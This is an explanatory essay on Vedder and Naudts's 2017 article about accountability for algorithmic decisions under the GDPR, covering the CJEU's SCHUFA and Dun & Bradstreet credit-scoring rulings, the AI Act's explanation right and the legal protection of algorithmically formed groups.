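# Anton Vedder and Laurens Naudts on accountability for algorithms in big data

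## What the paper means by accountability and why algorithms resist it

Banks, employers, police forces and online shops use algorithms to help them make decisions about people. Algorithmic accountability is the problem of getting whoever uses the algorithms to answer for those decisions. In *Accountability for the Use of Algorithms in a Big Data Environment* (2017), Anton Vedder and Laurens Naudts concluded that European data protection law only partly solves this problem.

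Vedder and Naudts both worked at the Centre for IT & IP Law of KU Leuven in Belgium. Vedder had written on data mining and group profiles since the 1990s, and Naudts began a doctoral project on fair and unfair differentiation by algorithms at the end of 2017, according to his entry on researchportal.be. Their article appeared in "Justice in Algorithmic Robes", a special issue of the *International Review of Law, Computers & Technology*. The EU had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, but it would apply only from May 2018. Vedder and Naudts were therefore reading a text that no regulator had yet enforced, and several of their complaints concern wording whose meaning was still uncertain.

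The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (the data subject). Processing is any operation on the data. The data controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process them. When a bank scores loan applicants, for example, the bank is the controller and each applicant is a data subject. A controller must handle the data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect them for specified purposes, take no more than those purposes require, keep them accurate and secure, and stop holding them in identifiable form once the purposes no longer require it. These rules don't apply to a system that processes no personal data, however much it affects people.

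These definitions are still in force. The EU is negotiating a reform of its digital laws, the Digital Omnibus. Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged.

Vedder and Naudts define an algorithm as an encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output, and Big Data as the practice of linking and comparing large data sets to find patterns. They limit themselves to algorithms that deal with people, individually or in groups, though they believe that algorithms applied to seeds, medicines or the weather can change human lives too. They ask what form accountability should take when the algorithms are highly complicated and the results sometimes concern people other than those whose data was used. They admit that they cannot yet answer in any detail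 and offer only "rudimentary contours of starting points". They also accept the GDPR's general policy of permitting useful processing and asking for an account of it, and they try to work within it.

### Two ideas of accountability

In the abstract, Vedder and Naudts define accountability as the ability to provide good reasons that explain and justify actions, decisions and policies to a "(hypothetical) forum of persons or organizations". The forum is whoever receives the account, such as an affected individual, a regulator or a court. They do not elaborate on this definition in the body of the article, so it helps to compare it with a stricter one, which they do not cite, by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration.

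In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted a test for whether a given EU agency or official was subject to accountability at all. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". All of these elements have to be present. An agency that merely puts its files online does not pass, because no particular forum is required to look at them.

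Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens insists on the possibility of a sanction, since without it he sees only a non-committal supply of information. He chose the broader word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are often good at securing redress. Damaging publicity also counts as a consequence.

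The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. If a lender has written a careful justification of its scoring system, covering every kind of refusal, but no one has a right to see it, the lender is accountable by Vedder and Naudts's definition, because it could give good reasons to a forum if there were one, but not by Bovens's. If instead a regulator can summon, question and fine the lender, but the lender's staff have no idea why the system refuses the people it does, Bovens would find an accountability relationship, though one in which the lender will do badly. Vedder and Naudts would say the lender lacks accountability. Complexity matters so much to their argument because they treat accountability as an ability, and a controller that cannot understand its own system does not have that ability.

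In the later *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens separated accountability as a virtue, a quality of organisations that behave openly and fairly, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call them to account afterwards. Vedder and Naudts's definition has elements of both, since it treats accountability as an ability of the actor, like a virtue, but also includes a forum. They even count an impact assessment, in which the controller studies a system's risks before using it, as a form of accountability, because it makes the controller analyse whether its own actions are desirable. By Bovens's stricter test, this self-examination is at most preparation for an account until a forum can question it.

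O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) find Bovens's idea of the forum too narrow and add other settings in which people answer to one another, including a "bazaar" of ground-level exchange. Still, Bovens's insistence on consequences points to a weakness in the 2017 definition, which omits them. The omission does little harm where the GDPR applies, because data protection authorities can fine a controller regardless of the definition. But Vedder and Naudts worry a good deal about uses of algorithms that fall outside the GDPR, where a hypothetical forum may be the only one available.

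Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate" that it does, a rule with roots in privacy guidelines that the OECD issued in 1980. Vedder and Naudts conclude from this, in a single sentence, that the controller must also answer for algorithmic decisions. They use the term loosely, and towards the end they write of "processors", which in the GDPR are those who handle data on a controller's behalf. They do not discuss who should pay when a decision does harm, and mostly ask to whom the controller should answer, for what, and whether before or after the system has run.

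### Technical complexity

Vedder and Naudts divide the difficulties into technical and contextual ones. The first technical difficulty is that most of the people affected by an algorithm's result don't have the training to read the language it is written in. Programmers use a notation related to mathematics and logic, which software then translates into binary code for the machine.

Vedder and Naudts, drawing on work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, point out that even experts who can read a program's source code may still struggle to understand how it will behave on a large body of data. This is true whether the program is meant to predict something or only to describe it. Some programs also deliberately include a random step, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Many systems run several algorithms over the same data to arrive at the best answer, and Vedder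 and Naudts give credit scoring and Netflix's rankings as examples. A person who understood each algorithm would still have to work out how they produced a given score together.

An algorithm also needs data to do anything. Somebody has to collect information and put it into a form the algorithm can process automatically. Some of it is excluded or given less weight along the way, often by other algorithms. Any of these steps can change the result while the code stays the same, as can an input produced by somebody else's algorithm. Vedder and Naudts conclude that inspecting the code has to be combined with inspecting where and for what task an organisation uses it.

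Vedder and Naudts mostly describe an algorithm as something a programmer writes out, which is now dated. In machine learning, the programmer writes a training procedure, and the rule that sorts people consists of numbers the procedure derives from data. The rule therefore does not appear in the source code. Vedder and Naudts touch on this only when they cite the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who lists the characteristics of machine learning among the causes of opacity, alongside trade secrets and technical illiteracy. Machine learning makes their point about experts much stronger. Their point about laypeople who cannot read code matters less, since reading the code would not reveal the rule.

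### Complexity that comes from context

Similar techniques can arrange shopping suggestions, rank job applicants or pick out suspects for the police, and their effects on people depend on how they are used. Vedder and Naudts cite the geographer Rob Kitchin's observation that an algorithm's effects are local and contingent, because it works together with particular data, technologies and people under changing conditions, so nobody can determine those effects from the program alone.

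Values enter at several points. Designers, perhaps unwillingly, make choices that carry assumptions, the data may be slanted, and somebody chose the system's purpose. Yet many people take the output as fact because they believe the "computer knows best". Vedder and Naudts do not think examining the designers' choices would settle whether a decision is desirable, since the designers' bias is only one of the things that shape it. A system may treat a person according to patterns in past data rather than anything that person has done. The patterns may also mark out "random groups", whose members would not recognise what they have in common.

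Vedder and Naudts put commercial secrecy last on their list, with some hesitation. Firms keep algorithms secret to protect their business, and because firms are part of an algorithm's surroundings, Vedder and Naudts classify secrecy under context. They distinguish it from the other items because it impedes understanding without being an intellectual difficulty, and because people chose it and could choose otherwise. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* (2018) makes the same distinction in a review of objections to full transparency. One objection is that companies would lose their competitive edge. Another is that sophisticated algorithms are usually opaque by nature, which would limit the value of disclosure even if every company agreed to it.

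### Which obstacles block a justification

Vedder and Naudts hold that algorithmic accountability is possible only if one can overcome this complexity and clearly understand how decisions are made. Whether they are right depends on what the controller has to supply. They ask whether the GDPR's duty to explain an algorithm's logic calls for its "mathematical sequence" or for the "substantial argumentation" behind the decision. Their definition of accountability requires good reasons for the decision, rather than a technical description of how the inputs became an output.

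Unreadable code makes it impossible to describe how a decision was reached, but the decision can still be justified. If a loan officer turns down an applicant because of four missed payments, the applicant can dispute that reason without either of them reading the bank's software. Random decisions can be justified too. Schools with too few places sometimes hold a lottery and defend it as fair, and a tax office can defend choosing returns to audit at random. If the controller stores the random numbers, it can even repeat the draw.

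Unpredictable behaviour and combinations of algorithms do more damage, though how much depends on whether the controller is trying to justify a policy or a single decision, both of which the definition covers. A bank can defend its policy of using a scoring system by showing that the system predicts defaults better than its loan officers did, even if it doesn't know how the system arrives at any one score. But if nobody can tell which factors produced a particular refusal, nobody can rule out that the cause was an error in the file or the applicant's neighbourhood, and a good overall record doesn't settle the matter for an applicant who suspects this. Vedder and Naudts's demand for a clear understanding therefore seems right for single decisions, but it is too strict for policies.

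Data raises the opposite problem. An engineer may be able to describe every operation from input to score while the bank cannot justify the result, because it bought the input from a broker and does not know whether it is accurate. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) suggests a way to address such failures. It borrows from administrative law the practice of treating a decision as a whole process, and looks for points in that process where someone could review it or intervene. A reviewer using this approach could question the purchase of the broker's data without examining the model.

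Purposes and built-in values are much of what a justification is about, so they hardly obstruct one. Vedder and Naudts note that a controller can disclose what an algorithm is for even if its code is unintelligible, and perhaps should. Justification is harder when there is no settled purpose to disclose. Much of the appeal of Big Data, they observe, lies in running algorithms over data to discover new uses for the data. A controller that does not yet know what it is looking for will find it hard to justify looking, and technical skill will not help. Effects that vary with the setting cause a milder version of this problem, because the controller can only estimate them before the system is in use.

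Of the impediments Vedder and Naudts list, secrecy fits their 2017 definition worst. A firm that hides its algorithm from outsiders may still understand it fully, and read literally, the definition makes that firm accountable because it could give its reasons to a hypothetical forum. Vedder and Naudts can hardly have meant that, since they count secrecy as an impediment. Bovens's definition fits secrecy better because it requires a forum that can question the firm. Secrecy does remove the ability to give reasons in one situation, when a bank licenses its scoring system from a vendor whose contract keeps the workings closed. The bank is still the controller and must answer to its customers for reasons that only the vendor knows.

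## Whether a right to an explanation is enough

Under the GDPR, a customer whom such a bank turns down can ask how it reached its decision, and she has some rights against decisions that a machine makes alone. Vedder and Naudts welcomed both protections but thought them insufficient. The EU's highest court has since interpreted these rights generously, and some of the 2017 criticism no longer holds.

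### The rights on paper

Under Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR, a controller that takes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers must give the data subject "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets it from another source, and Article 15 when the person asks for the information.

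Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An example in Recital 71, part of the preamble, is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

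### The objections

Vedder and Naudts hold that transparency helps a forum to assess a decision but does not amount to accountability. A lender could tell applicants why it uses an algorithm and which categories of data it collects, but not which factor weighed most, and still comply fully with the GDPR. Vedder and Naudts also ask whether the "logic" to be explained means the mathematics or the reasons, which the GDPR does not settle.

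Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a firm may escape it by putting an employee between the algorithm and the applicant. Even where it applies, people have to invoke the right themselves. Vedder and Naudts describe the right as a form of privacy "self-management", a term they take from the legal scholar Daniel Solove. Each person must work out what an automated decision will mean for her, and do so again for every new system, which most people have neither the time nor the knowledge to do.

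Asking for a human reviewer may not help much either. Vedder and Naudts suspect that the mathematical basis of an automated decision gives it "de facto validity", so reviewers will be reluctant to overrule it. They give no figures on how often reviewers defer or how often firms add a token employee, so both points are predictions.

Their last objection is that when a decision builds on the result of an earlier algorithm, whoever is responsible for the decision may know nothing about that algorithm and can account only for the final stage. This is normal in consumer credit, because lenders buy scores from agencies.

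### Whether the right existed at all

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation", and the press repeated the claim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi rejected the claim in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision. For a credit-scoring system, the general explanation covers the types of data it considers, the categories in its decision tree and what lenders do with the score. The specific explanation covers one applicant's score, the data that counted in her case and their weights. Except with simple models, a controller can give the specific explanation only after the decision.

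Wachter and colleagues found no binding right to an explanation of a specific decision. The safeguards listed in Article 22 include human intervention and the chance to be heard and to challenge the decision, but not an explanation. Recital 71 mentions one, but recitals are not binding. An earlier draft of the regulation contained the right, and lawmakers seem to have left it out on purpose. Article 15 was a more promising basis, since a person can invoke it after a decision. But Wachter and colleagues concluded that it too covers only the general functioning of a system, based on how countries had applied the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive. They called this more limited right a "right to be informed".

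Other lawyers disagreed within the year. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that information is meaningful only if it enables people to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé found a right to what they called legibility in the GDPR. Both pairs read the provisions together and considered the purpose of the information, whereas Wachter and colleagues had put more weight on the wording and drafting history. The matter was still open in 2019, when Castets-Renard, in *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond*, again found no right to an individual explanation.

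### When a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. Lawyers usually call the judgment SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. The agency scores a person by placing her in a group of people with comparable characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did.

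A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. The agency gave her her score and outlined its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

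That court saw the problem that Vedder and Naudts had described. If only the lender decides, SCHUFA has no duty to explain the logic of its score. The lender may have that duty but cannot fulfil it, because it generally lacks the information.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as a decision. It tested three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the Court read broadly because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. On this point the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The agency that calculates a score therefore falls under Article 22 and has to explain the score if a lender "draws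 strongly" on it.

The judgment answers the objection about chains when the chain is short and one link dominates, and it puts the duty on the party that has the information. It also weakens the objection about the human in the loop, since a bank clerk who signs the refusal does not change how the agency produced the score. But a lender that treats the score as one consideration among several may not draw on it strongly enough for the judgment to apply. In a long chain where every algorithm contributes a little, no link may play the determining role. The judgment also does little for the customer of a bank that licenses a vendor's software and runs it in-house, because the vendor scores nobody and the bank must still explain.

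The CJEU also settled whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions or allows them until somebody objects, a point on which Wachter and colleagues had found the text ambiguous. The Court read it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the individual invokes it, so a firm needs a valid exception before it automates a decision. Vedder and Naudts had assumed that the individual chooses whether to be subject to the processing, and much of their worry about time and knowledge depends on that assumption.

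The EU may still rewrite Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal would turn the article into a list of cases in which firms may automate significant decisions. It would also let them automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported that talks with the Parliament and the Commission were still to come, and in mid-November Turki was still writing of planned changes (2026, netzpolitik.org, *Digitaler Omnibus*). At the beginning of December 2026, then, the Omnibus has not changed Article 22.

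### The refused phone contract

In SCHUFA, the Court established who must explain a score, but not what the explanation must contain. That question reached the Court after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

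An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The agency had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. CK tried to have the decision enforced, but the Vienna city authorities refused in January 2020. She challenged the refusal, and Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the city's administrative court, asked the CJEU what such information must contain.

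The Court replied in February 2025. According to its press office's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a controller could say how far different data would have changed the result.

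Suppose Dun & Bradstreet used CK's age, her payment record and the length of time at her address (the details are invented). To satisfy the Court, the agency would have to tell her that it used these three facts and that, for instance, a recent move counted heavily against her. A formula with three coefficients would not be enough. The agency might add that she would have passed after two years at the same address. CK could then check whether it had the right moving date, or argue that a recent move has little to do with paying €10 a month.

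As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* sets out, the Court reached this result by reasoning that Article 15 exists to let people use their rights under Article 22 to express a view and contest the decision, which they cannot do without an explanation. Selbst and Powles had argued much the same. Wachter and colleagues were right that Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards, but the right they denied now exists under Article 15. The Court also interpreted "logic" as something much closer to reasons than to mathematics. A lender can no longer comply just by naming its purpose and its categories of data.

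The press summary provides for secrets but mentions no exception for systems too complex for their controllers to understand. Testing the system may partly solve this problem. Even without knowing how the system works inside, the agency can change the length of CK's stay at her address and run it again to see whether a longer stay would have helped her. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), saw promise in explanations based on this kind of outside testing, partly because they can avoid revealing trade secrets. They also warned that the quality of these explanations suffers when a decision depends on many variables. An agency that uses three thousand facts instead of three has to choose which changes to mention, and it could choose the least embarrassing ones.

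Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a controller that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake. The agency can therefore no longer decide for itself what to keep secret from CK. She may still never see the weights, so *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls the ruling a first step for consumers.

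### Decisions with a human in the loop

Both judgments concern solely automated decisions. France had already gone further for its public authorities. Its Digital Republic Act of 2016, which Edwards and Veale (2018) describe in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, requires them to explain on request how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to a decision about a person. They must also disclose the data and their source, the operations carried out and, where appropriate, the weights as applied to that person. These duties still apply when an official takes the final decision, but they do not bind private firms.

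Article 86 of the AI Act extends a similar idea to companies. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of an AI system the Act lists as high-risk, such as one used for credit scoring or recruitment. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act's rules apply in stages, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

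Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it largely answers the objection that a firm can avoid having to explain a decision by adding an employee. If CK's operator had run a high-risk scoring system itself and let a clerk confirm each refusal, she could have asked the operator for an explanation. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, which should help the bank with a secretive vendor. Article 86 fits CK's actual situation less well, because Dun & Bradstreet used the scoring system and the operator took the decision, so it is unclear which of them would owe her the explanation. She would do better to rely on the GDPR and SCHUFA.

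### What an explanation can achieve

Edwards and Veale doubted that better explanation rights would do much good. They wrote that even an ordinary request for one's own data takes a great deal of time and persistence, and that mainly journalists and insiders use such requests effectively. CK's case, which concerned a contract worth €120 a year, supports their view. The CJEU gave its answer more than five years after Vienna refused to enforce her rights, and the national court still had to apply it.

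But one person's persistence can benefit others. The judgment prompted the Austrian data protection authority to write to the financial services trade body about what people may now demand when firms score their credit (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Organised groups can also do things that an isolated customer cannot. Turki mentions Uber drivers who used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers. Lack of time and knowledge remains a serious obstacle for anyone acting alone.

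Edwards and Veale make a further argument, which would hold however good the explanations were. Bias often becomes visible only when someone compares many users. CK could learn that her address counted against her, but not whether the agency repeatedly marks down the same kind of people. Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy", in which a right seems to offer a remedy but improves nothing. They preferred to improve systems before use and to give regulators and civil society organisations the means to examine a system as a whole.

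Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation &lt; Justification*, object to the whole debate because they think explaining what the rules are is useful only as a means to "justifying why the rules are the way they are". After the 2025 judgment, CK can find out that a recent move lowered her score, but Dun & Bradstreet does not have to show her that recent movers default more often, or that it is fair to hold a move against someone who wants a cheap phone contract. Vedder and Naudts also asked for good reasons that justify a decision as well as explain it, so their complaint that transparency is not yet accountability still applies.

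But Gillis and Simons go too far in calling the debate about individual explanations misguided. If Dun & Bradstreet had the wrong moving date, an explanation would be all CK needed to get it corrected. Their criticism is more convincing when the data are correct and the rule is bad. A customer can then complain about the rule, but she has neither the data to test it nor the power to make the agency change it.

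The objection that reviewers defer to the algorithm has weakened the least. Castets-Renard pointed out that the right to human intervention gives people a human to deal with, but not a better understanding of the decision. The reviewer may also be unable to examine the decision properly if it depends on other firms' data and algorithms or on an opaque model. The kind of explanation the CJEU requires would at least give the reviewer specific facts to check. The AI Act also requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. But a reviewer can be aware of that tendency and still approve every refusal, particularly if her employer expects her to review a hundred files a day.

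## Whether the law protects groups formed by algorithms

An algorithm that turns down one customer usually turns down others for the same reason, and those people may share nothing they would notice. In 2017, Vedder and Naudts thought that neither data protection law nor discrimination law suited such groups. Both laws cover more than Vedder and Naudts acknowledged, but they still protect these groups less than people who share a sex or a religion.

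### Random groups

Vedder and Naudts use the term "random groups" for people whom an algorithm has grouped because of a correlation. The firm that defines the group chose the correlation for a purpose, but the group looks random to its members, who don't know that they belong to it and could not guess what defines it. Vedder (2018), in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, imagines that people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier are found to have a higher risk of an incurable disease.

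Findings about such groups are often non-distributive, meaning they are true of the group on average but not necessarily of each member. Vedder and Naudts describe a woman who, as a member of a random group, has a statistically high risk of lung cancer, yet may be "the healthiest person on earth". Both statements are true, and which one matters depends on who is using it. An insurer pricing a policy for the whole group can rely on the average, while a doctor who has examined her will go by her own health. If the risk were distributive, she would have it herself, whatever group she was in.

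Vedder had already raised the problem in *Privatization, Information Technology and Privacy* (1997), using the example of Dutch health insurance. The bodies running the public scheme held records on about 60% of the population and had begun to merge in practice with private insurers. Privacy law stopped them from using the records of identifiable people to sell insurance, but they could turn the records into a profile of a postcode, send attractive offers to healthy streets and refuse supplementary cover to applicants from unhealthy ones. Vedder knew of no insurer that had yet refused anyone this way. By 1999 he was calling the danger deindividualization, the habit of judging people by a group's characteristics instead of their own.

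Vedder's remedy was "categorial privacy", which would protect individuals when information about a group can harm them as much as information about themselves. He argued that consent would not help, because a resident who withheld her records would only make the profile less reliable, and the insurer could still judge her by it. He also rejected a collective right, because the group's members don't know one another and have no means of deciding anything together.

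But non-distributive statements are not always objectionable. The doctor's good prognosis also rests on what happened to earlier patients with similar scans, and a lender that refuses someone over missed payments relies on how other people who missed payments behaved. Missed payments differ from the dog and the car because the applicant knows about them and can see how they relate to a loan.

### A thousand refused applicants

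In a hypothetical case, a lender's algorithm finds 1,000 applicants who share a combination of browser settings, typing rhythm and time spent on the form. Of these, 8% would default, compared with 2% of all applicants. The lender refuses all 1,000, which avoids 80 defaults but also turns away 920 people who would have repaid.

If the lender earns €50 on each repaid loan and loses €1,000 on each default, lending to the whole group would earn 920 × €50 = €46,000 and lose 80 × €1,000 = €80,000, a net loss of €34,000. Refusing the group makes commercial sense, as it would for any group with a default rate above about 4.8%.

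The 1,000 people share no protected trait, since they include men and women of every age and origin in the usual proportions. They also can't tell that they belong to a group, because each knows only that the lender refused them. If two of them met, they would have no reason to compare how they type.

Vedder and Naudts identify gaps in both data protection law and discrimination law. A group's 8% default rate does not identify anyone, so data protection law may not cover it. If the lender anonymised its old loan files before searching them for patterns, the search may escape the GDPR too. They also worry about people whose data nobody has collected, but who encounter a profile built from other people's data at a job interview or in local advertising. Discrimination law is built around listed sectors, such as employment and education, and listed grounds, such as gender, race and religion,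 which do not include typing rhythm.

Vedder and Naudts propose a broad notion of "unfair differentiation", which would include unjust unequal treatment that the law does not yet cover, whether or not the victims belong to a historically disadvantaged group. They concede that as algorithms classify people more often, fair differentiation may increase too. The invented lender, for example, might find another pattern among applicants with no credit history, whom it used to refuse, and discover that only 1% of them default. But they do not explain how to tell fair differentiation from unfair.

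### The limits of personal data

The data protection gap is narrower than it looks, because a lender that compares a named applicant with the pattern and records a match is processing data about her. Vedder accepted in 2018 that data protection law covers non-distributive profiles once someone applies them to "demonstrable individual persons", though he noted that people often do this as a separate step after the automatic process ends. All 1,000 applicants therefore have rights under the GDPR. SCHUFA also scored people by placing them in groups.

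Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, goes much further. She starts from guidance that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2007, under which information can relate to a person in three ways. It may be about the person (content), someone may use it or be likely to use it to evaluate or influence them (purpose), or its use may be likely to affect their rights and interests (result). The effect need not be major, as long as someone may treat the person differently from other people. The CJEU took a similar approach in *Nowak* (2017), a case about a candidate's exam script.

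Purtova's test case is weather data from Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven. A project there used sensors to record rainfall, temperature, wind, sound, video and the WiFi signals of visitors' phones, partly to predict and calm bad behaviour. Purtova argues that the rainfall figures are personal data, even though they are not about anyone, because they are in a database that the project is likely to use to assess and influence visitors, whom the other sensors make identifiable. By this reasoning, a default rate that a lender plans to use on its applicants could also be personal data.

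Purtova welcomed this breadth for the time being, but she expected it to fail once nearly everything was personal data and nobody could comply with duties as heavy as the GDPR's in every situation. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023) replies that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless.

The CJEU's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) gives some support to both sides. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes that only the Board could match to names. Some commenters complained that the Board had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed.

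The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author, without any need to examine its purpose or effect, which fits Purtova's broad reading. But it also held that coded data are personal for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the people behind the codes. The Court treated the Board's duty to inform people separately, judging it from the Board's own position when it collected the comments, and the Board could identify the people who wrote them. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

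If the invented lender sent coded loan files to a consultancy that had no reasonable way of recovering the names, the GDPR might not apply to the consultancy's search for patterns. The lender would still have to tell its customers about the consultancy, and the GDPR would apply again when the lender used a pattern to assess an applicant. Data protection law therefore covers loan refusals but, as Vedder and Naudts feared, still largely leaves out anonymised research on groups.

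The Digital Omnibus has not changed this. The Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, but the member states oppose this.

People whose data nobody has collected are still the hardest to protect. The GDPR applies to automated processing and to organised files. An interviewer who has read that people from a certain district change jobs often, and quietly marks a candidate down for it, may be using neither. If an insurer mails its best offer to one street but not the next, residents of the second street receive nothing that would prompt them to question the decision.

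Even where the GDPR applies, it doesn't forbid the refusals outright. It can help an applicant discover that her typing rhythm counted against her, but its rule on accurate data is little help when the group's default rate really is 8%. She could appeal to the GDPR's requirement of fair processing, but she would need to know what fairness demands. Naudts later explored fairness in data protection in *How Machine Learning Generates Unfair Inequalities and How Data Protection Instruments May Help in Mitigating Them* (2019). An impact assessment, for instance, could make the lender count the 920 good customers it turns away, but the lender would still have to decide whether turning them away was unfair.

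### Open and closed lists of grounds

The EU's equality directives contain closed lists of protected grounds. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, shows how firmly the CJEU has kept them closed. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), the Court refused to add sickness to the grounds in the employment directive. In *Kaltoft* (2014), it held that obesity counts only if it amounts to a disability. It also refused to combine age and sexual orientation into a new ground for David Parris, whose pension scheme denied his partner a survivor's pension because the couple had not entered a civil partnership before Parris turned 60. Irish law did not yet allow them to do so. Wachter infers from these rulings that the Court is unlikely to protect video gamers or dog owners, let alone groups that nobody can understand.

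Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et décisions algorithmiques*, a report for the Council of Europe, likewise found that most discrimination statutes do not cover new categories that do not correlate with a protected trait. He thought that distinctions based on such categories could still be unjust, for example if they reinforced social inequality. He also thought that additional rules should differ by sector because different sectors involve different values.

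Europe also has equality rules with open lists of protected grounds. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, which include property and social origin. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights ends its list with "other status", and the Strasbourg court has read those words broadly. In *Clift v United Kingdom* (2010), it accepted that a prisoner's length of sentence could be a status. Vedder and Naudts describe equality law as a set of listed grounds and contexts, which leaves these provisions out. If a tax authority picked people for investigation because of an obscure correlation, those people would have at least an arguable case under these provisions.

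The invented applicants would have a weaker claim because their lender is a private firm. The Convention binds states, and the Charter binds EU institutions and, when they are implementing EU law, the member states. In *Kaltoft*, the Court found that the Charter did not apply to a dismissal for obesity because EU law did not regulate it. Article 14 also allows a difference in treatment that has an objective and reasonable justification, and anyone defending the refusals would cite the 8%. An open list of protected grounds lets more people bring claims, but judges then have to decide what makes a distinction unfair.

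Some patterns correlate with a protected trait, and then the ban on indirect discrimination may apply. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a firm that defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If immigrants live further from work on average, this definition disadvantages them however well they do the job. Wachter warns that such a link is hard to prove, because a firm can mix people within its groups in a way that hides the effect on women, for example. The invented example assumes no such link, but a real applicant would have to investigate whether one existed without knowing who the other 999 were.

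### The missing test of unfairness

In the 2018 essay, Vedder adds that random groups trouble people because it may be unfair, and may go against the value of individuality, to judge someone by a group characteristic that she doesn't know of or that depends on her circumstances instead of on herself. He also asks whether people should have a right not to learn bad news from a profile, just as patients in many countries can decline to hear unexpected results of medical tests. He leaves a broadly composed authority to weigh such interests but gives it no rule to apply.

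The concern for individuality suggests asking whether the lender could check applicants individually, as a doctor can examine the woman in the lung cancer example. The lender has a poor excuse for refusing everybody if a payslip would separate most of the 920 from the 80, and a better one if nothing it could reasonably ask for would do so.

Wachter comes closer to a test. Discrimination law often protects traits that people cannot change, and Wachter argues that algorithms create an artificial version of such traits. A person cannot leave a group that she can't see, that has vague or shifting boundaries, that she never chose to join and that has no name. This matters because people plan their lives around criteria they know. A pupil who wants to go to university can work for good grades, but she can't work towards a typing rhythm if she doesn't know which one the algorithm favours.

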